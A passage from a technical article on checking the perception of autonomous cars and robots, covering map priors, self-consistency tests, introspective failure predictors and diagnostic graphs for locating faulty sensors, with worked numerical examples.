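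In a later test on changed crosswalks from the same dataset, *RTMap* recognised 48.9% of changes and 66.0% of unchanged cases. Its average of 57.4% was better than the earlier method's 54.1%, but it still missed more than half the changes. *SceneEdited* (2025) provides a larger test that pairs outdated 3D maps of whole city areas with real camera and lidar data. It uses the lidar data to leave out changes that the camera could not have seen, since a mapped object may be missing from an image only because a van is in front of it.

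Lambert and Hays warn that treating the map as certain can lead to confident but wrong assumptions. For example, if the software assigns zero probability to a pedestrian being in a place, no sensor evidence can raise that probability, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A map should therefore be allowed to lower the probability of a detection, but not to set it to zero.

### Asking a vision-language model

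Fixed rules cannot cover everything that might make sense on a road, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives such a model a front camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it. The monitor outputs "safe", "unsafe" or both, and the designer sets the highest acceptable probability of missing an unsafe path. Because the monitor checks the plan, it does not show which detection is wrong. Conformal methods also set their thresholds from labelled examples, so the bound on missed unsafe paths depends on how well those examples represent real driving.

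A vision-language model can make the same errors as the detector it checks. *BetterCheck* (2025) finds that such models overlook objects in traffic images and report others that are not there, and concludes that they need their own safeguards. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) proposes a repeatable way to measure these errors during development. The measurements could help engineers choose a model, but they do not show whether it is right about the current frame.

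### When a real object fails the test

Most of these checks test whether an object is normal, so they can reject a real object that is abnormal. Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck as an example of a familiar object in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a truck that is normally 4 m high and 2.5 m wide is lying on its side across the road. It is now only 2.5 m high, it points across the lane, and part of it may be outside the mapped road, so it could fail the tests of size, direction and position at once.

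The truck fails all three tests because it has tipped over. A designer who treated the failures as independent evidence would wrongly conclude that the truck is almost certainly a phantom. More tests of what is normal would not help, because the truck would probably fail those too.

What happens next depends on whether the check is a filter, which deletes the entry, or an alarm, which keeps it and marks it as doubtful:

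| Entry that fails the check | Filter | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | The car drives on | The car may brake for nothing |
| Overturned truck | The car may hit it | The car can still brake |
| Real pedestrian with a wrong speed | The car may hit the pedestrian | The planner can allow for other speeds |

Filters can also delete far more real objects than phantoms when phantoms are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 nearby objects on the list is a phantom, and the shadow check performs as it did in the tests by Hau and colleagues. Of 100,000 such objects, it would flag 94 of the 100 phantoms and about 6,900 real objects. A filter that deleted every flagged object would remove about 73 real objects for each phantom.

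Hau and colleagues consider such mistakes less serious because the larger object behind the wrongly flagged one stays on the list. But if the wrongly flagged object is a pedestrian standing 4 m in front of a truck, a car that stops just short of the truck will already have hit the pedestrian. Attackers can also use a filter to erase real objects by putting false points into their shadows. Hau and colleagues therefore added a second test to recognise this attack. In their analysis, 86% of real shadows were empty, and in those cases an attacker would need at least 200 points to defeat the test.

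The planner can respond to an alarm according to which value is in doubt. Buerkle and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case for the value that failed the check. For example, if a pedestrian's speed is implausible, the planner can keep the detected position and plan for the most dangerous speed a person could have. If the object's class is in doubt, Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a broader one, such as "vehicle" when the network cannot distinguish a car from a truck. Similarly, the overturned truck could stay on the object list as an obstacle of unknown type.

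If a check only raises an alarm, the car still reacts to phantom objects. Deleting suspect detections can be reasonable where the scene is predictable. Ferreira and colleagues describe a filter for objects that move in a regular cycle, as on a production line, which discards detections that are not where the cycle would put the object at that moment. On a public road, the best reasons to delete a detection come from tests that do not depend on what is normal. If the lidar has a clear view and records the road surface both where the object should stand and behind it, a solid object is probably not there, however unusual the reported object is. This test can wrongly rule out a high trailer, because lidar pulses can pass underneath it and reach the road.

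## Comparing one network's outputs with each other

A small robot may have only one camera and one neural network. Engineers can still check the network's output by running the network again on an altered copy of the image. They choose an alteration, such as mirroring, that changes the correct output in a known way. They then undo that change in the second output and compare the result with the first output.

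### A mirrored image

Let x be the image, f the network, T the transformation of the image, and S the change that T should cause in the answer. If the network is right on both images, f(T(x)) = S(f(x)). The residual is therefore

r(x) = D( f(x), S⁻¹(f(T(x))) )

where S⁻¹ undoes S, and D measures the difference between two outputs. For a small change in brightness, S leaves the answer as it is. For mirroring an image W pixels wide, S moves a point from horizontal position u to W − u.

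Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide and shows a van and the pedestrian 40 m ahead. These are the left and right edges of their boxes, in pixels:

| | Van | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the original image | 300–400 | 700–715 |
| Expected output for the mirrored image | 880–980 | 565–580 |
| Actual output for the mirrored image | 880–980 | 570–585 |
| Actual output after mirroring back | 300–400 | 695–710 |
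| Intersection over union with the original box | 1 | 0.5 |

The pedestrian's box has moved by 5 pixels, which is 0.2 m at a distance of 40 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At least one of the two boxes must therefore be off by 2.5 pixels or more. A disagreement gives a lower bound on the larger of the two errors, but when the boxes agree, they could both be wrong by any amount.

Comparing the outputs for an image and its mirror image reveals an error only if the error isn't mirrored too. Suppose the true box spans pixels 700–715, and the network places every box 5 pixels too far left. It outputs 695–710 for the original image and, after mirroring back, 705–720 for the mirrored one. The difference is 10 pixels, twice the error. But if the network shifts the box towards a bag in the pedestrian's hand, the bag changes sides in the mirrored image and the error can change sides with it,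 in which case the two boxes match exactly.

Rahman and colleagues describe a study of networks that locate parts of objects, in which this "mirror error" correlated highly with the true error. But the transformation has to suit the task. Mirroring turns a left arrow on a traffic sign into a right arrow, so S has to change the class as well. A strong blur can erase a distant pedestrian, and then even a perfect network would give different answers for the original and blurred images.

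Every altered image requires another run of the network. If a run takes 30 ms, only three fit into the 0.1 s between lists, so the car can check the original against two altered copies.

### Box stability and detector accuracy

Engineers can also disturb the network instead of the image. In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) set randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, a technique called dropout, and run it again. They pair the boxes from the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm. The box stability score is the average overlap between paired boxes over a whole set of images.

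To test it, they collected ten labelled datasets with vehicles and made 50 altered versions of each, for example with different brightness or colours. They fitted a straight line from stability to accuracy on the versions of nine datasets, then used it to estimate the detector's accuracy on the tenth. They repeated this for each dataset, and did the same for pedestrians with nine datasets. Accuracy here means mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row below follows from the true accuracies they list:

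| Method of estimating accuracy | Average error, vehicles | Average error, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Box stability | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Best method based on confidence | 4.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Guessing the average of the other datasets | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |

Box stability works clearly better than confidence for vehicles but hardly better for pedestrians. On one pedestrian dataset where the true accuracy was 11.8, the estimate was off by 6.3 points. Yang and colleagues observed the strong correlation only where accuracy was above about 15. The score also did less well with Swin, a newer type of network, where a confidence-based method was more accurate for one of the two detectors they tested.

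The score is a poor guide to accuracy on the current frame. Yang and colleagues found only a weak link between the two on single images, and needed more than 50 images for a good estimate. At ten images a second, 50 images take 5 s, in which the car in the running example travels 75 m. The score also averages only over paired boxes, so a pedestrian detected in one run but not the other doesn't lower it. A check for missed objects therefore has to report unpaired boxes separately.

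More recent methods get the second set of boxes in different ways. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) go back to altering the image and measure how well the boxes overlap across the altered copies. On KITTI and Open Images, a large collection of photos, they report over 90% congruence between their score and three measures that need labels. They propose using the score to compare detectors in use and to find situations where a detector does badly.

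*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's accuracy from boxes it has already produced. Most detectors first propose many overlapping boxes for each object, then keep the most confident one and delete the others. The method compares the boxes before and after this step, and also uses the confidence of the overlapping ones. It estimated accuracy better than earlier methods on images that Yoo and colleagues had corrupted to varying degrees. It needs the least computation of these methods because it doesn't run the network a second time, but it has nothing to compare if the network proposes no box near the pedestrian.

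### Two viewpoints

A second viewpoint also gives the network a different image with a predictable answer. If two parallel cameras sit a distance B apart, an object at distance Z shifts sideways between their images by

disparity = f·B / Z

where f is now the focal length in pixels. With cameras 0.5 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian at 40 m should shift by 12.5 pixels. Ramanagopal and colleagues used this constraint to find missed objects. It can test positions too, if the software gets the distance from somewhere other than the boxes, for example by matching the texture of the two images. If it calculates the distance from the boxes themselves, a 1-pixel error in one box changes the result by about 3 m.

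Cars with cameras all round also have overlapping views. An object where the front and side views overlap should appear in both images, and its two boxes should map to the same place on the road. The network already runs on every image, so the comparison adds almost no computation, but it covers only the overlapping strips. A stereo pair covers much more of the scene ahead but doubles the number of times the network must run.

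Unlike a mirrored copy, a second viewpoint adds information. A lamp post that hides part of the pedestrian from one camera may hide less from the other. But the same weights process both images, so clothing that the network doesn't recognise can make it fail on both.

### Depth, segmentation and other outputs

Many networks produce several descriptions of one image, such as the distance to every pixel (depth) and the class of every pixel (segmentation). These descriptions constrain each other. *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that finds a ball where the depth output shows a flat surface, which means at least one of the two is wrong. *TriangleNet* (2022) describes methods that require the borders in the depth output to line up with those in the segmentation.

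Depth also constrains motion in the image. *Multi-task learning with cross-task consistency for improved depth estimation in colonoscopy* (2023) describes a method that uses predicted depth and camera movement to calculate how each pixel should move between two images, then compares this with the movement another network estimates. If a car drives 1.5 m towards a lamp post 40 m ahead and 2 m to the side, the post should move outwards by 1.9 pixels. If the depth output wrongly puts the post at 20 m, the calculation gives 4.1 pixels. The comparison is weakest straight ahead, because a point exactly in the direction of travel doesn't move in the image, whatever its distance. It also assumes that the object is stationary.

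Where no formula links two outputs, Zamir and colleagues train a network to convert one into the other. They then compare each output k with the versions of it that they get from the other outputs:

Energy(k) = average over i ≠ k of ( |f_ik(f_i(x)) − f_k(x)| − μ_i ) / σ_i

Here f_i(x) is output i for the image, and f_ik converts that output into output k. Standardizing each difference with its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i puts all the comparisons on one scale. A high energy means the outputs contradict each other more than usual.

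The networks were trained on indoor photos. On new photos from the same dataset, energy had a correlation of 0.67 with the true error, so it accounts for about 45% of the variation in error. It also distinguished the indoor photos from street scenes and video game images with an AUROC of 0.95, but that is easier than detecting the changes a car has to notice, such as light rain turning into heavy rain. When the indoor photos were blurred more and more, energy rose along with the error.

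Comparing one output with n others requires n extra predictions and n conversions, which takes a lot of computation if each one needs a separate network. It takes much less if one network already produces depth and segmentation and the check only compares their borders. Outputs that share most of a network are not necessarily consistent, however. Zamir and colleagues found that their network with shared layers was much less consistent than the networks they had trained for consistency.

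### When disagreement equals error

In these experiments, disagreement and error rise together, but the amount of disagreement can't be read directly as an error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a case in which the two rates are close. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random starting values. If two networks are each wrong on a third of images, they could disagree on anywhere from none to two-thirds of the images. In one experiment with small photos, the networks were wrong on 33.7% of test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%.

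Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. For every class k and every share q, this means

P(the true class is k | a share q of the networks output k) = q

If the group of networks is calibrated, a pedestrian is present in 90% of the images in which 90% of the networks report one. For these images, the probability that one of two randomly chosen networks reports a pedestrian and the other doesn't is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A randomly chosen network is wrong in 10% of the images with a pedestrian and 90% of those without, so its error rate is also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. For any share q of networks reporting a pedestrian, the disagreement and error rates are both 2q(1 − q), so they are also equal over all images together.

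The proof doesn't depend on what makes the predictions vary, so it would also cover one classifier running on randomly altered copies of an image, provided that the shares of its answers are calibrated. Calibration averaged over all classes is enough. If that holds only approximately, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error. In the experiment above, this limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.

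Calibration can fail when conditions change. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that developers trained in summer and that then meets people in winter clothes. Suppose the group of networks now reports fewer pedestrians than there are:

| Share of networks that report a pedestrian | Share of images that contain one | Disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% |
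| 10% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, all the networks learned from the same summer images and make the same mistakes, so their disagreement is zero even though half the answers are wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested such changes with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks first trained on a large general photo collection, disagreement stayed close to error for most combinations of training and test images. The exceptions were training on photos and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photos. The disagreement rate alone does not identify these exceptions.

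*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the approach circular, because testing whether the group is calibrated on new data requires labels for those data. It also shows that disagreement is the error rate that the group's own probabilities predict, so it can be no more reliable than those probabilities. In the paper's experiments, calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable when high disagreement suggests that something is wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that without prior knowledge of calibration, their method needs the labels it was meant to avoid.

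### Training can remove the disagreement

Developers often add mirrored images to the training data to make a network more accurate. The network then learns to give matching answers for both versions, including when both answers are wrong. In fact, anyone can make a network pass the mirror check without any training, by averaging its two outputs:

g(x) = ½ ( f(x) + S⁻¹(f(T(x))) )

Mirroring the input only swaps the two terms, so g's outputs for an image and its mirror image always agree. Averaging removes the constant 5-pixel shift in the earlier example, but the box still moves towards the bag.

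Training for consistency made the outputs of Zamir and colleagues' networks much more consistent, but the average error per pixel on the main test set hardly changed. In the paper's units, it went from 2.27 to 2.29 for depth and from 5.95 to 6.08 for the direction of surfaces. The networks did improve on fine details, which contribute little to these averages, and on a second indoor dataset the depth error fell from 1.99 to 1.63. The training was useful, but judging it by the gain in consistency would greatly overestimate the gain in average accuracy.

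Even without such training, the check is limited because the same weights produce all the outputs. Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors between networks that differed only in their starting values, and a network compared with itself lacks even that difference. If the network has never learned to recognise an object, it will probably miss that object in the altered images too.

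Engineers can keep the check partly useful by leaving a few of its transformations out of training. They also need to measure how many real errors the check reveals on labelled images. If the detector misses 100 pedestrians in the original images and finds only 30 of them in the altered copies, the check can catch at most 30% of such misses, even if it rarely raises a false alarm.

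## Training failure predictors on consistency labels

A consistency check that runs on the road needs a second sensor or extra network runs for every frame. Engineers can instead run the check offline on recorded drives and use the results as labels. They then train a failure predictor, a second model that predicts from the current input alone whether perception is wrong. Robotics researchers call this introspective perception.

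Offline, the check can also use data recorded after the moment being checked. Suppose the camera channel in the running example doesn't detect the pedestrian until the car is 25 m away. The car takes a second to get from 40 m to 25 m, so about ten lists lack the pedestrian. Because the pedestrian stood still, software can work out afterwards where they were in those ten images and label each one as a miss. If the cause was low sun in the lens, a predictor trained on many such images may recognise the problem next time while the car is still 40 m away.

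### From recordings to alarms

The first step is to record data that allow a later check. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, describe two sources of labels. One is a better sensor, which only a few robots in a fleet need to carry, or a slower and more accurate algorithm that processes the recordings offline. The other is time, because a robot's estimate of an earlier state usually improves as more measurements arrive. The second step turns these into labels. With the time-based source, the error label is

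e(t) = x̂(t) − Φ(x̃(t−k))

where x̂(t) is the new output, x̃(t−k) is the revised estimate of an earlier state, and Φ carries that state forward to time t. For example, if the revised estimate puts the pedestrian at 40 m in the previous frame and the car has since moved 1.5 m, the distance should now be 38.5 m. An output of 41 m gets an error label of 2.5 m.

In the third step, engineers train the predictor to output the label from the raw image, either for the whole image or for each part of it. They should hold out whole drives for testing. At 30 images a second, neighbouring images are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set.

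Next, engineers choose the score above which the predictor raises an alarm. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) sort the test images by predicted reliability, keep only the most reliable share, and calculate the perception system's average error on those images. As they reject more images, the error falls if the predictor is good and stays the same if it is useless. Plotting the error against the share of images rejected shows how much accuracy improves with each extra rejection.

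Developers repeat the last step whenever they change the perception model, because the new model fails on different images. They can get new labels without new driving by running the new model on the stored recordings and repeating the check. Rabiee and Biswas suggest adjusting the existing predictor after a small update instead of training it from scratch. They assume that such updates hardly change the pattern of errors. Developers can test this assumption by comparing the old labels with the new ones.

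### A drone in a forest

Daftry and colleagues built a failure predictor for a drone that estimated distances with a single forward camera. The drone chose between 78 possible paths, each 5 m long. On training flights it also carried a stereo camera, and software used each camera separately to work out which paths would lead to a collision. The label was the share of paths on which the two results agreed. The team collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation.

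The predictor received each image together with the apparent motion of its pixels. Whenever the predicted failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down for 3 s without turning, to get better images. It flew more than 1,000 m on average before a pilot had to intervene, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 m/s. A light tether held the drone throughout, as regulations required.

The predictor also picked out bad images better than the distance algorithm's own uncertainty estimate did. But the drone's reaction doesn't suit a car, which at 15 m/s would travel 45 m in those 3 s and hit the pedestrian.

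### IVOA: phantom and missed obstacles

A single score for the whole image doesn't show where the problem is or what kind it is. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a predictor that does, for a small ground robot that detects obstacles with stereo cameras. For the training data, the robot also carried a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light. For each point on a grid in front of the robot, both systems decided whether the floor was free within 10 cm:

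| | Kinect finds no obstacle | Kinect finds an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo finds no obstacle | Correctly free | Missed obstacle |
| Stereo finds an obstacle | Phantom obstacle | Correctly detected |

The software cut out the camera image patch around each point and gave it one of these four labels. A 1.4 km drive produced about 120,000 images and 6 million patches.

Rabiee and Biswas ran the predictor on each patch 20 times with dropout and used the variation between runs as a measure of its uncertainty. When they discarded the 30% of patches with the highest uncertainty, accuracy averaged over the four labels rose by about 6 points to over 96%. The Kinect also supplied the test labels, so this figure measures the predictor's agreement with the Kinect, including any mistakes the Kinect made. Strong sunlight disturbs the Kinect, so the researchers could collect outdoor training data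 only when there was little sun.

They also trained a predictor for a second stereo algorithm. The first algorithm missed a textureless wall that the second found, and each predictor was right about its own algorithm. If developers replaced the first algorithm but kept its predictor, they would get a false alarm at that wall.

### IV-SLAM: unreliable parts of an image

In visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), a robot works out its own position by following small features, such as corners, from image to image while it builds a map of them. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) labels each feature with its reprojection error, the gap between where the feature appears in the image and where it should appear given the map and the estimated camera position. A predictor learns from these labels to estimate the error for every part of an image. The robot uses the estimates to take fewer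 features from unreliable areas and give them less weight, not to raise an alarm.

| Test | Measure | Without the predictor | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a campus, over 7 km | Average distance between tracking failures | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulated car, over 60 km | Average distance between tracking failures | 313 m | 450 m |
| EuRoC, recorded drone flights | Average position error | 5.64% | 4.74% |
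| KITTI, recorded drives | Average position error | 0.77% | 0.77% |

The researchers had collected the first two datasets to include reflections, glare and moving shadows. On KITTI, where the original system never lost track, the predictor had almost nothing to improve. It also caused more failures in two of the simulated drives. During fast turns, few features stay in view from one image to the next, and the robot could not replace the features it had rejected.

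Reprojection error is a good label only if the estimated camera position is roughly right. Rabiee and Biswas compared that position with one from lidar and created no labels for frames that failed a chi-square test. This keeps bad labels out but also removes the frames in which the system did worst. They argue in their 2023 paper that smaller errors are enough to learn from. For example, the robot's own shadow often causes errors in a few features without making the robot lose track, and a predictor that has learned this can help when the shadow fills most of the image. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) makes a similar argument for navigation. Crashes are too rare to learn from directly, so the method predicts perception errors and then uses them to predict navigation failures.

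Both the drone and the obstacle predictor use AlexNet, a network design from 2012. A modern network might well get better results from the same labels, but it could not correct the labels.

### How label errors carry over

Suppose that the camera channel is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recorded frames. A comparison with lidar catches 60 of these errors and also raises a false alarm in 2% of the 900 correct frames. The labels are then:

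| | Labelled as a failure | Labelled as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception is wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Perception is right | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

A predictor that reproduces these labels perfectly finds only 60 of the 100 errors, and 18 of its 78 alarms are false. It still scores 100% if developers test it against labels from the same check. A more realistic predictor might find 80% of those 60 errors, or 48 of the 100.

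How much damage the 40 wrong labels do depends on why the check missed those errors. Let p be the probability that perception is wrong on a certain kind of image, c the share of errors that the check catches on such images, and f its false-alarm rate. Then

P(labelled as a failure) = c·p + f·(1 − p)

With enough data, the predictor learns this probability instead of p. If the check misses errors at random, c is 0.6 for every kind of image, and the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.58p. The predictor still ranks the images correctly, but its scores are too low. A score of 0.31 corresponds to a true error probability of 50%, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 83%. Developers can correct for this by lowering the alarm threshold.

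Now suppose the 40 errors all occurred in fog, where camera and lidar both missed the pedestrian. For foggy images c is 0, so even if perception is wrong in half of them, the check labels only 1% as failures. For clear images on which perception is always right, it labels 2% as failures. The predictor therefore learns to rate fog as slightly safer than clear weather, and no threshold would flag the foggy images without flagging the clear ones too. More data from the same check would reinforce this. The predictor still misses the errors that both sensors make, even though it no longer uses the second sensor.

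A second check with a different weakness can correct some of the labels. If the camera detects the pedestrian in the fog once the car is close, the software can go back and label the earlier frames as misses. If this catches 30 of the 40 remaining errors, the labels cover 90% of all errors.

People also need to examine a random sample of the frames labelled as correct. In the example, 500 such frames would contain about 22 errors, enough to show that the check misses many errors and what conditions those errors share. Developers can then correct the labels and add these frames to the training data. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) uses a comparable mix of many yes-or-no labels and a few detailed explanations to train a model that detects robot failures. It reports a failure detection rate up to 30% better than earlier methods.

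Other recent work uses consistency to improve the perception model itself. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026) trains a drone's gate detector for consistency, using data the drone collects itself. This may remove errors, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the detector is right, as training on mirrored images does.

### An early warning at low cost

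A failure predictor can raise an alarm about the first image of a pedestrian, when there is no earlier detection to compare with. It also doesn't need to wait for the perception model's output. The alarm doesn't show whether anyone is there, but the car can slow down. If glare makes detection reliable only up to 20 m, the car in the running example should drive at no more than 12.4 m/s so that it can stop with its 1 m reserve.

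Rabiee and Biswas (2023) measured the computing time of failure prediction for a neural network that estimates distances from stereo images. Their predictor took 17 ms per image, while running three copies of the distance network and comparing their outputs took 245 ms. The 17 ms apparently excludes the distance network itself, which has to run anyway. If one copy takes a third of the 245 ms, running it with the predictor takes about 98 ms. That is 2.5 times as fast as running the three copies and would just fit into the 0.1 s between lists.

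### When the scene is new to both models

In the same study, they trained the distance network and the predictor in a simulated city and then tested both in a simulated residential neighbourhood. They counted a pixel as a failure if its distance was wrong by more than 1 m. The share of such pixels rose from about 2.5% in the city to 4.7% in the neighbourhood. The paper's precision and recall figures appear to be averages over failed and correct pixels. On that reading, these are the separate rates that follow from them:

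| Method | City: failures found | City: false alarms | Neighbourhood: failures found | Neighbourhood: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure predictor | 80% | 5% | 74% | 11% |
| Three copies of the distance network | 74% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| Three failure predictors | Not tested | Not tested | 79% | 13% |

The predictor still found most failures in the new surroundings, but its false-alarm rate doubled, and only about a quarter of the pixels it flagged were real failures. As a remedy, the researchers tried averaging three predictors, which found more failures but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold on a single predictor would have a similar effect.

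The simulator also supplied exact distances as labels, which no real-world check can do. The high false-alarm rates in *TRIM* suggest that predicting missed road users on real data may be harder still.

The predictor and the perception network are both trained models with the same input, so Rabiee and Biswas consider whether they are prone to the same errors. They argue that the predictor's task is easier, because a network can recognise that an image is dark even when it is too dark to estimate distances from. This argument is convincing for darkness, glare and blur, where the image lacks information, but much less so for the dog that the perception network has no class for. The image of the dog is clear, and the predictor's training may not have marked dogs as difficult.

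Their main remedy is to keep collecting data wherever the robots work, which is practical because nobody has to label it by hand. This makes unfamiliar scenes rarer, but it helps with a scene only after a robot has met it and the check has caught the error. Discarding uncertain predictions, as in IVOA, leaves the planner with no prediction for part of the image, and the planner should treat that part as unreliable. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe another approach in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. The robot records how well its perception has worked at each location and offers autonomous driving only where the record is good. That would suit a shuttle on a fixed route, although roadworks or a change in the weather can make the record out of date.

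## Combining checks in a diagnostic graph to locate the fault

Most failed checks could have been caused by a fault in any of several components, and with dozens of checks, engineers can't write a rule for every combination of results. A diagnostic graph links each possible fault to the checks it can cause to fail, so software can search for the faults that best explain all the results.

### Failure modes, tests and scopes

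Antonante and colleagues first list the failure modes, the specific ways each part of the perception system can go wrong. At any moment, each failure mode is either active or inactive. They define separate failure modes for outputs, such as the camera's object list, and for modules, the programs that produce them. This is because the planner needs information about which outputs are wrong, and engineers need to know which module failed.

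Each test has a scope, the set of failure modes it responds to. For example, a test that compares the number of objects on the camera and lidar lists has two failure modes in its scope: a phantom or missed object on the camera list, and the same on the lidar list. The results of all tests at one moment form the syndrome.

The graph has a node for each failure mode and each relation, with lines connecting each relation to the failure modes it involves. Each test provides one relation. Others come from prior knowledge, for example that the camera module must have failed if its list is wrong. Because the graph uses only test results, engineers can include almost any existing check in it. For example, an out-of-distribution detector is a test with a single failure mode in its scope.

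### What a pass or a fail implies

The software can only draw conclusions from a test result if it has a model of how the test behaves. Antonante and colleagues define three models without probabilities:

| Model | No fault in the scope | Some of the faults in the scope | All of the faults in the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

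The OR model overstates what comparisons between sensors can detect, because two lists that both lack the pedestrian agree. Weak-OR allows a check to pass in this case. Under Weaker-OR, a pass implies nothing, but a fail still proves that the check's scope contains at least one fault.

None of the three allows for false alarms. The Noisy-OR model does, by giving each failure mode i in the scope a detection probability dᵢ and a false-alarm probability aᵢ. The probability that the test passes is a product with one factor for each failure mode:

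P(pass) = product of (1 − dᵢ) for every active i and (1 − aᵢ) for every inactive i

Suppose a test compares camera and lidar, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.01 for both. If neither is faulty, the test passes in 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of cases. With one fault it passes in 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9% of cases, and with two faults in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Noisy-OR thus treats two simultaneous faults as easier to detect than one. This is wrong for common-cause failures, because two channels that miss the same pedestrian always pass the comparison. The graph can use any table of probabilities, so engineers can estimate the two-fault case separately.

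### Three sensors compared in pairs

If a car compares its camera, lidar and radar channels in pairs, the syndrome has three entries. The table shows which combinations of faulty channels could produce each type of syndrome:

| Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Possible faults, OR tests | Possible faults, Weak-OR tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | None | None, or all three |
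| Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera | Camera, or lidar and radar, or all three |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Any two, or all three | Any two, or all three |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Impossible | All three |

If at most one channel is faulty, the second row means the camera is at fault. But if lidar and radar are wrong in the same way, Weak-OR tests can produce the same syndrome, and the software then wrongly identifies the camera as faulty, as with the range readings of 40, 46 and 46 m.

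In the fourth row, the only explanation under Weak-OR is that all three channels are faulty. In practice, a false alarm in the camera–lidar test may be much more likely, which is a good reason to use probabilities.

With only two channels, a camera and a lidar, there is a single consistency test, which either passes or fails. Two results can't distinguish three cases (no fault, a camera fault or a lidar fault), so the test can detect a fault but not locate it.

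### How many faults the tests can locate

Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this question in 1967 for computers with many processors that test each other. In their model, a healthy processor's tests are always correct, while a faulty processor's tests may give any result. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in the first version of *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, illustrate the model with five processors in a ring, each testing the next. If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5 reports it and no processor reports 3, 4 or 5. If processor 2 is also faulty, it may wrongly pass processor 3, and the results can be the same as before. The ring can therefore locate one fault but not two.

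A second line of research, consistency-based diagnosis, starts from a model of how a device should behave. De Kleer and Williams published a method of this kind in 1987, and Raymond Reiter published a general theory the same year. The software assumes that every component works and predicts the device's outputs. Each wrong prediction yields a conflict, a set of components that can't all be working. A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that includes at least one member of every conflict. Nobody has a model that predicts the correct output of a neural network, so a diagnostic graph gets its conflicts from failed tests between outputs.

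The diagnosability of a graph, written κ, is the largest number of simultaneous faults that the tests can always identify correctly. This requires that no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same syndrome. Checking every pair of sets quickly becomes impractical, but for Weak-OR tests with two failure modes each, Antonante and colleagues adapt a theorem from the work on processors. A graph with N failure modes can identify up to κ faults if it meets three conditions:

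- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- Every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The first condition requires healthy channels to outnumber faulty ones. The second requires enough comparisons for each channel, and the third rules out graphs whose parts have too few tests between them. Three channels compared in pairs meet all three conditions for κ = 1. Two channels fail the first, since (2 − 1)/2 is less than 1. Locating any two faulty channels takes at least five channels in total.

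Engineers can also join the graphs of successive frames and add tests between them, such as a test that the pedestrian hasn't vanished in plain view. Antonante and colleagues prove that the joined graph is at least as diagnosable as its least diagnosable frame. It can also be more diagnosable. The revised *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) compares camera, lidar, radar and fused object lists and raises κ from 1 to 2 by joining two frames. However, a camera that is wrong in both frames counts as two faults, so a κ of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the tests can identify two faulty sensors.

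They also fed wrong satellite positions into a simulated car for 0.1 to 0.4 s at a time. Their monitor detected the problem in every test. It correctly identified the faulty components in 46.43% of cases with two joined frames, but never with single frames. The car's position estimate had followed the wrong satellite data, so there were two faults in a graph that could locate only one. This problem is likely in any system that compares a fused result with its inputs, because the fused result often contains the errors of its inputs.

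### Three ways to search for the faults

Antonante and colleagues compare three methods of inferring the faults from a syndrome. The simplest looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that is compatible with every relation:

minimise f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N, subject to all relations

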